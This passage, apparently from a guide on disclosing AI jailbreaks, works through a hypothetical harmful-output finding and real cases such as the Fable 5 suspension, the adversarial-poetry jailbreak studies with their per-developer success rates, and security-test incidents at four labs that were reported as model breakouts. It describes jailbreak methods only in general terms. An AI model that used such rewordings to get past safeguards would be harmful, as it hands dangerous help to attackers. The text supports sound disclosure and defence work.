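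Anthropic hasn't published how many extra false alarms the new classifier causes. Moussouris had predicted this drawback when she wrote that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. Her claim that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed was less accurate, at least if Anthropic's figure is right and the aim was only to block this one technique.

A blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. A user could therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless another filter blocks the request. If the finding was minor, as Anthropic says, little harm will follow, but the fix will also have done little for public safety.

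It is less clear how far the government checked the repair. The *Miami Herald* article says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it supports Anthropic's claim that the original safeguards were good. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

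### Whether to tell the provider or a government first

An evaluator with a new finding can tell the provider first, a government first, or both at once. For most findings, the provider should come first because it has the logs, can reproduce the output, and is the only party that can fix the model. A government told first will usually have to ask the provider about the finding anyway.

Telling a government too early can also do harm. Officials may not have the time or technical staff to judge a jailbreak, and the quickest remedy they can demand is withdrawal of the model. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a problem that took over two weeks to repair. Security teams lost access to a tool they were using for defence, and so did ordinary customers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

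A government can warn people outside the AI industry, put pressure on a provider that ignores a serious problem, and have its own specialists test the model independently. For the boiler finding, the most useful agency might be a workplace safety regulator, which could ask the manufacturer whether the cut-off can be made harder to disable. That change would help even if other models give the same answer.

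#### When the provider is slow

The clearest reason to tell a government after telling the provider is that the provider has been slow. The evaluator should set a date for this step in the first report, so that it doesn't look like a punishment later. Harrow wrote to Example AI on 18 September. If Harrow uses the 15-day limit that Anthropic sets for software makers who don't respond, it would go to a coordinator or a government body on 3 October.

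A provider that doesn't respond to a report should be treated differently from one that is slow to fix the problem. If Example AI has acknowledged the report, reproduced the answer and given a date for the fix, a government can add little by hurrying it. If Example AI has acknowledged the report but disputes the severity, Harrow could propose that a body such as AISI or CAISI review the evidence. That would give both sides a technical opinion without asking anyone to order a withdrawal.

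#### When the danger is urgent

If people are already using the harmful output, or if one answer could help someone kill many people, the evaluator should tell the provider and the government within the same hour, and each message should name the other recipient. Waiting for the provider would leave the public exposed, and telling only the government would delay the fix.

Urgency depends on the likely harm and how soon it could happen, not on how impressive the jailbreak is. The Amazon finding concerned the strongest public model, but nobody has reported an attack that used it. Suppose Harrow found the boiler request on a public forum, with replies from people who said they had tried it at work. That would be urgent even though the failure is narrow, and Harrow should call the police or the safety regulator as well as Example AI.

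#### When the finder has a commercial interest

A company that finds harmful outputs has a reason to exaggerate them if it competes with the provider, and a reason to keep quiet if it sells the provider's models. Amazon competed with Anthropic and also sold its models. Sending the provider a dated, written report first protects such a company from the suspicion that it used a regulator against a rival. Such a report would also have settled what Amazon told Anthropic and when.

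A reseller may still have reasons to tell a government as well as the developer. It may know that a hospital or a bank depends on the model, and doubt that the developer will act against its own revenue. It may also have a duty to answer when a government customer asks about security. If it tells both, it should first have an outside expert check the finding, then send both the same document, with its own financial interests disclosed. The expert should be acceptable to both sides, which is easier to arrange before there is a dispute. A reseller can also stop offering the model to its own customers, if its contracts allow, without waiting for anyone else.

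#### What to put in a report to a government

An official may know much less about jailbreaks than the provider's staff, so the report has to make the limits of the finding clear. Harrow could send the same summary it sent to Example AI, with four additions:

- what Example AI has been told, on what date, and how it responded
- how other models performed on the same request, or a plain statement that nobody has checked
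- what Harrow wants the agency to do, such as repeat the test or warn boiler operators
- any payment or investment that gives Harrow an interest in the result.

The comparison with other models needs the most care, because much of the Fable 5 dispute was about it. Harrow tried only one other model, so it should tell the agency that the sample is small. As with Example AI, Harrow should send the exact request and the answers only over a secure channel. A phone call may be the fastest way to arrange one, but Harrow should send a written summary the same day, because officials passing on a spoken warning can easily turn "one narrow failure" into "the safeguards don't work".

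### What companies now promise to tell governments

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to share more with the US government. If it identifies a "significant" jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also join a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities established by a presidential order of 2 June 2026. For models that advance the most sensitive capabilities, it will give officials earlier access to the models and their safeguards.

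Anthropic's promise fills part of the gap in the reporting laws, because it covers jailbreaks that haven't harmed anyone. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline, and it decides for itself which findings qualify. Its draft severity scale could eventually provide a threshold.

Other companies have made looser promises. In 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that they would work towards sharing information with governments and one another about attempts to get around safeguards. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was consistent with that commitment, which doesn't specify who should be told first. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group agreed to share with trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google aims to inform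 the authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk to the public that Google hasn't dealt with. A jailbreak alone wouldn't trigger that commitment, because it depends on what the model can do.

These promises also affect people who report to the companies. A tester who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak should assume that US officials may see it. Harrow is in Ireland and has its own clients, so before reporting anything, it should ask Anthropic whether the company would pass on Harrow's name, its methods or only the finding.

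## Telling other developers and the public

Suppose that by November, Example AI has fixed most of the boiler failure, but two of Harrow Testing's 30 unseen rewordings still produce the six steps. Other developers don't know about the finding, although their models might give the same answer. Harrow has to decide whether to warn them, what to tell the public, and whether either can wait until the last two rewordings stop producing the steps.

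### Why one finding can concern many companies

Most developers teach their models to refuse by showing them thousands of requests they shouldn't answer, and the models learn to recognise similar ones, as a *New York Times* article carried by The Indian Express explains. A harmful request may get through if it doesn't resemble the examples. Because the leading companies use the same basic techniques, a request that gets past one company's model may get past another's.

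For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems, each containing a harmful request, and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies. The models ran with their default safety settings. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote and classed 62% as harmful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20 poems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

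Even the least successful of the 20 poems got harmful answers from six of the 25 models. No company had more than five models in the test, so every poem affected at least two companies.

Twenty hand-written poems might be unusually good, so Bisconti and colleagues had a model turn 1,200 requests from a public safety benchmark into verse and compared the results with those for the plain originals.

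| Developer | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

A company may correctly rate a finding as minor for its own model even though it is serious for a competitor's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers to the verse (0.6%) than to the plain requests (2.3%), so a tester who tried only that model would have had no reason to warn anybody. DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers to the same verse most of the time.

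The percentages are weaker evidence of how much dangerous information the models gave, because the graders could count compliance alone as harm. All three graders were also among the 25 models tested. People checked a sample of 600 answers and largely agreed with the graders. Bisconti and colleagues call their figures a probable lower bound, but that is hard to reconcile with their own remark that automated graders tend to count too many answers as harmful. The gap between verse and prose is more convincing than either figure alone, because the same graders judged both.

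The newspaper article says that poetry tricked 31 systems, but the study tested 25. The number 31 matches a later study by the same lab, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on benchmark requests rewritten in five styles other than poetry. About 4% of the original requests got harmful answers, against about 55% of the rewritten ones. Every model gave some harmful answers to the rewritten requests, from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. The graders had instructions to classify an answer as unsafe when in doubt, which probably raised the 55% figure more than the 4% figure, since a flat refusal leaves little room for doubt.

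*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) criticised the poetry study for not controlling for how complex the wording was. Verse itself might have caused the failures, or any unusual text might have had the same effect. The later study's results for the other five styles favour the second explanation. If that is right, training a model to refuse harmful poems would leave most of the problem unfixed.

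### Whether the nine companies heard first

The Italian researchers contacted all the companies before publishing the poetry study and offered them the full dataset, according to Euronews (2025). Bisconti told reporters that only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the findings (eWeek, *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*).

Neither account gives the date of the messages, so it's unclear whether the companies had days or months to act. The poetry paper doesn't mention the warning. A paper on a harmful finding should include a short record of whom the finders told, when, and what each company replied. Readers could then judge whether the companies had a fair chance to respond, and other researchers would learn which contact addresses get a reply.

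The group withheld its harmful poems and printed a harmless example in their place. A follow-up paper, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), withholds both the prompts and the models' answers and describes its template only in general terms. This protects less than it seems to when a paper's title reveals the method, because anyone who read that poetry worked could try writing some. The newspaper article printed the opening of one harmful prompt, so finders should agree with journalists in advance on what not to quote.

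### Reaching several developers at once

#### The finder writes to each company

The Italian group took the most direct route, which also lets the finder control what each company receives. But each company has its own form and judges severity differently, and the finder has to keep track of them all. A tool such as FLARE-AI can save some typing, but the finder still has to get the companies to agree on a disclosure date.

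Contacting companies directly can work well when there are only a few of them. In 2023, researchers found a way to extract hidden parts of OpenAI and Google models through the companies' ordinary APIs. They told the providers of every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several providers whose services they had no evidence were vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work there. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the researchers published in March 2024.

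Harrow can do the same without testing anyone else's model. It could tell other developers that one model gave instructions for disabling a safety device, that theirs may too, and that Harrow will send the exact request through a secure channel. Each developer can then run the request on its own model.

#### A coordinator does it

The finder can submit one report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which proposes a common publication date and handles disputes about it. CERT/CC normally publishes about 45 days after the first report, whether or not a remedy exists, but it can change the date when circumstances justify it. Companies may also take a message from CERT/CC more seriously than one from a small firm they don't know.

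CERT/CC has handled machine-learning flaws for some years. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC issued a public note, but Cattell and colleagues point out that the flaw never received a CVE number. When they wrote in 2024, the CVE catalogue's managers recognised only two entries for machine-learning flaws.

The lack of a shared reference number makes coordination harder. If nine companies each open a ticket under their own name for a problem, they can't easily tell whether they are discussing the same one. The finder can partly solve this by creating a reference number and including it in every message.

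The boiler answer may still be a poor fit for CERT/CC, whose process is designed for security vulnerabilities. Harrow could ask before filling in the form, since CERT/CC might suggest a better contact even if it declines the report.

#### The companies share it themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

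- vulnerabilities in their models, which can include ways around safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to misuse the models
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

A universal jailbreak that works on several members' models fits the first of these. The boiler answer fits less well because it is narrow and the Forum focuses on large-scale dangers.

The Forum can be faster than a coordinator because its members already have contacts and confidentiality terms. But an outside finder isn't a party to the agreement and may not learn whether a company passed the report on, so the finder should ask each provider whether it has told anyone else.

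The Forum's limited membership is the larger problem. Of the nine developers in the poetry study, only Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta belonged to the Forum after its 2024 expansion. Harmful answers increased most in models from DeepSeek, Google, Qwen, Mistral AI and Moonshot AI, and of these developers only Google was a member. If Anthropic had shared the poetry finding through the Forum alone, it wouldn't have reached four of the five developers that needed it most.

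### Speed, leaks and rivals

Telling more companies sooner gives them more time to protect their customers, but it also means more people know about the finding. For example, researchers told chip makers in 2017 about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The news came out on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and worked out what they were for.

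That happened without any company breaking its promise, because the repair itself was a clue. A repair to a hosted model reveals less, since nobody outside can read the new classifier. But someone already using a jailbreak will notice when it stops working at one company, and may try it on the others the same afternoon. This is a reason to warn the other companies before the first repair goes live.

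Rivalry makes companies reluctant both to share reports and to receive them. The company with the flaw may fear that a competitor will use the report in its marketing or take it to a government, and the Fable 5 suspension shows how damaging that could be. The competitor may not want to receive the report, because ignoring a written warning would be awkward to explain later.

Companies may also worry about competition law, which limits what rivals can tell each other. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement predates current language models, so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers jailbreaks or harmful answers. Sharing technical details of a flaw is still much easier to defend than sharing prices or launch dates.

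A finder can reduce these problems by leaving the first company's name out of the warning. Once they know what to test, the other developers don't need to know whose model failed. Harrow should also check that its contract allows the warning. If it doesn't, Harrow can ask Example AI to give consent or to send the warning itself.

Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, need different treatment. Their developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have, so a long wait before publishing doesn't protect anyone using those copies. Secrecy is also less useful for these models. According to the newspaper article, people can already strip the safeguards from a downloaded model with very little effort, and someone who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak.

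### Four announcements about one issue

In the summer of 2026, four developers learned of a problem at about the same time but told the public at different times. The problem concerned incidents during security tests, not harmful answers, but the timing is relevant to any finding that involves several companies.

The tests ran on the Israeli firm Irregular's platform. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the incidents at all four companies were part of the same issue and said it had told the relevant developers in late July. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that Anthropic had raised the issue with Irregular first.

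| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The incidents occur during Irregular's tests |
| Late July | Anthropic alerts Irregular, and Irregular tells the other developers |
| Late July | Anthropic makes its incidents public |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| First half of August | Meta says it learned of its incident from Irregular and is investigating |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

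Constantin writes that for months the press covered these as separate breakouts by different models. Readers who saw one announcement after another could reasonably conclude that several companies had independently lost control of their systems, a mistake that one joint statement would have prevented.

But a joint statement has to wait for the slowest participant. If all four companies had agreed to publish together and Google had needed until 18 September, the public would have learned of Anthropic's incidents seven weeks later than it did. Google may have had good reasons for taking longer, such as contacting the owners of the affected systems.

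The first company to publish could avoid most of the confusion by saying that the problem came from a shared supplier and that other customers may be affected. It needn't name those customers. The supplier could also publish a short notice once every customer has received the warning, if its contracts allow. Harrow can likewise state in its first public summary of the boiler finding that it tested one company's model and that other companies' models may give the same answer.

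### Where the 90-day embargo comes from

An embargo is the agreed period during which nobody publishes. The 90-day custom comes mainly from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. When it started in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and then published the details, whether or not the patch was out. Other finders had used different periods, including CERT/CC's 45 days.

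The deadline gives a vendor a reason to act on a report it would rather ignore. It works because most software flaws can be fixed before the deadline. In 2019, Project Zero reported that vendors had fixed about 96% of its findings in time, so the team rarely had to publish the details of an unfixed flaw.

Some AI researchers have adopted the 90-day period. The team that got ChatGPT to emit pieces of its training data told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published at the end of November. But the period did not fit this case well, because OpenAI could within weeks block the particular request that caused the leak, while the model still had the data memorised.

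#### Why a fixed period fits poorly

A fixed embargo may end before the provider has a remedy. Some harmful outputs are never fully corrected, and occasionally the provider may not want to correct them. According to The Indian Express, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a loophole that let Claude attack computer networks, and the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. If LayerX had promised to stay silent until Anthropic closed the loophole, it might never have been able to disclose it.

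Publishing everything on day 90 is also a poor choice, because attackers benefit mainly from the exact request and customers don't need it. The published details of a software flaw help owners decide which patch to install, but customers of a hosted model have no patch to install. They can stop using the model, add their own filter or warn their staff without knowing the exact request.

Waiting has a cost too, because someone else may find the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that another person discovers the boiler request independently. The chance that at least one person does so within *m* months is

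1 − 0.9*ᵐ*

This comes to 27% after three months and 72% after a year. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how easily people could think of the request. It would be higher for plain wording, like Harrow's, than for a method that takes experts weeks to find. Secrecy is therefore less effective for simple findings than for complicated ones, even though more people can misuse the simple ones.

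A provider may also replace the affected version before 90 days have passed. The published finding then describes a model that nobody can use, so the finder should try to include a retest of the new version.

#### Two dates instead of one

Harrow could set separate dates for saying that the flaw exists and for explaining how to produce it. Project Zero has taken a similar approach since 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected and when the 90 days end, but not what the flaw is.

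For the boiler finding, the first date could be 17 December 2026, 90 days after Harrow's report. On that day, Harrow would publish the kind of harm, the success rate and the state of the repair. Harrow would describe the method on the second date, which would come once a retest had found no harmful answers to the original request or to the unseen rewordings, and once the other developers had had time to run their own tests.

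Example AI could use the second condition to delay forever, so the agreement needs regular reviews. Every 60 days, for instance, the company could show what it had tried and what still failed. If it stopped, Harrow would ask a coordinator to decide whether more detail would help the public enough to justify the risk. Harrow might never publish the exact request, but Example AI couldn't use that to hide the model's failure.

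Harrow should abandon both dates if the danger suddenly changes. If the request appears on a public forum, for example, the embargo no longer hides it from attackers and only keeps defenders uninformed. Harrow should then tell every affected developer the same day and publish a warning that doesn't repeat the request.

### Confidentiality after the repair

Unlike an embargo, a confidentiality agreement may never end. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty can say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's permission, they can't disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or information about the safeguards, test questions, models or other participants.

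Anthropic has some good reasons for this. A jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed may still work on another company's model, or on Anthropic's next one. A description of how the classifiers failed could help someone look for a related weakness. The questions are about biological threats, and publishing them would spoil the test for later participants. Participants also join voluntarily.

The terms nevertheless cover much more than these reasons require. A participant can't say that a jailbreak existed, how long Anthropic took to fix it or whether the fix worked, although none of that would help an attacker. The agreement also seems to prevent a participant from warning another developer, because it bars disclosure to anyone outside the programme. But Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other services, which suggests that such a warning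 is allowed. A participant should ask in writing, before signing, which of the two applies.

Anthropic treats other companies' flaws differently and will soon set a 30-day deadline for serious software bugs. Software is easier to fix completely than a model, but the argument that a deadline holds vendors accountable applies to both.

#### Publication as a check on providers

A provider that controls both the repair and the publicity can describe a partial repair as complete, and can reject a valid report with little risk. Cattell and colleagues describe a vendor that rejects a report by claiming its system is still within its normal error rate, a claim outsiders cannot verify. If the finder can publish the counts, other people can at least see what the vendor is rejecting.

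They also argue for disclosure with the example of a model that an independent auditor has declared free of demographic bias. If someone later finds bias against a group the auditor didn't examine, members of that group need to know so that they can change how they use the model, and the auditor needs to know so that its next audit covers them. A private report to the vendor would reach neither the group nor the auditor.

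Publication can also mislead. Cattell and colleagues note that a report can look damning without revealing a real flaw, which erodes trust in a system that works. A screenshot of one bad answer is an example. The remedy is to publish the number of attempts along with the failures, and to give the provider a chance to add its response.

Longpre and colleagues add that many people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because reporting channels are hard to find. Strict confidentiality could also contribute, since a researcher who wants public credit may prefer an unpaid post to a bounty that forbids any mention of the work. Other people keep jailbreaks to themselves so that companies won't close the loophole before they can use it.

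A fairer agreement would let the provider restrict publication of the method and the model's answers for as long as they are dangerous, but leave the finder free to publish that there was a finding, the dates and the result of the last retest. AISI already does roughly this when it reports finding universal jailbreaks without explaining how they work.

### A jailbreak that its finder withheld

The pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator usually posts his jailbreaks openly. In July 2026, he said he was withholding one that he claimed was universal.

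Withholding the method kept it from people who would have copied it, but it also kept other developers from testing their models against it. An announcement without the method isn't evidence that the jailbreak works, so readers should treat the claim as unconfirmed. Bounties and studies define "universal" differently, so even a sincere finder may use the word for something a provider would call narrow.

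Withholding a method from the public gives the provider time to work on a repair if the provider has the details. If it doesn't, the flaw stays open, and the main protection against a leak is the finder's own security. The provider may still be able to find the method by searching any logs from around the date of the announcement, because anyone who tests a hosted model sends the jailbreak to the provider's computers.

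A finder who doesn't want to publish a jailbreak method can still let others check that it works. A trusted body, such as a government institute or a coordinator, can choose harmless test questions that the model normally refuses, watch the jailbreak run on them and publish only the success rate. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of the written method to prove later that the text existed when the hash was published, which protects the finder's claim to be first.

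Harrow doesn't need publicity to get Example AI's attention, so it has no reason to announce a secret finding in the first week. If the company had ignored its report, a short public notice might have been useful pressure. Such a notice should name the company, the date of the report and the general kind of harm. It shouldn't hint at the wording, because thousands of people might then try to guess the rest.

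### What to publish, redact or withhold

How much detail a finder ever releases should depend on the severity of the harm, and when they release it should depend on the state of the repair. In the table below, a repair counts as complete only after a retest that includes reworded prompts the provider hasn't seen. "Summary" means the model and version, the kind of harm, the success rate with its uncertainty interval, the dates and the provider's response.

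The boiler finding belongs in the second row because it is only partly repaired, with two rewordings still working. Harrow can therefore publish its summary in December but should leave out the make of boiler and the request. A finder who isn't sure which row applies should start with the stricter one, because they can add detail later but can't withdraw it once it is public.

| Finding | No repair yet | Partly repaired | Repaired and retested |
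|---|---|---|---|
| **Low severity:** the answer adds little to what is easy to find | Publish the summary once the provider has had time to reply. Redact the exact request. | Publish the summary and a general description of the method. | Publish the request too, if it doesn't work on other models. Redact any harmful detail in the answers. |
| **Serious but narrow:** usable help with one kind of harm | Withhold everything during the embargo. When it ends, publish the summary and redact anything that identifies the target. | Publish the summary and say what still fails. Withhold the request and the answers. | Publish the method in general terms after other developers have tested their models. Withhold the answers. |
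| **Universal, or capable of helping to kill many people** | Withhold the method and the answers, and tell affected developers and a government. Publish at most a notice that a report exists. | Publish the existence of the flaw, the dates and the retest result. Withhold the method. | Publish only as much of the method as developers and independent experts agree is safe. Withhold the answers permanently. |
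| **Already public or in use** | Publish a warning and any protective steps at once. Don't repeat or link to the request. | Update the warning with what still works, in general terms. | Publish the summary and a timeline of the response. Withhold the answers. |
| **Illegal to hold or share** | Withhold all the material. Take legal advice before publishing even a description. | Publish only what the lawyer and the authorities have cleared. | Publish the existence of the failure and the repair, if cleared. Withhold the material permanently. |
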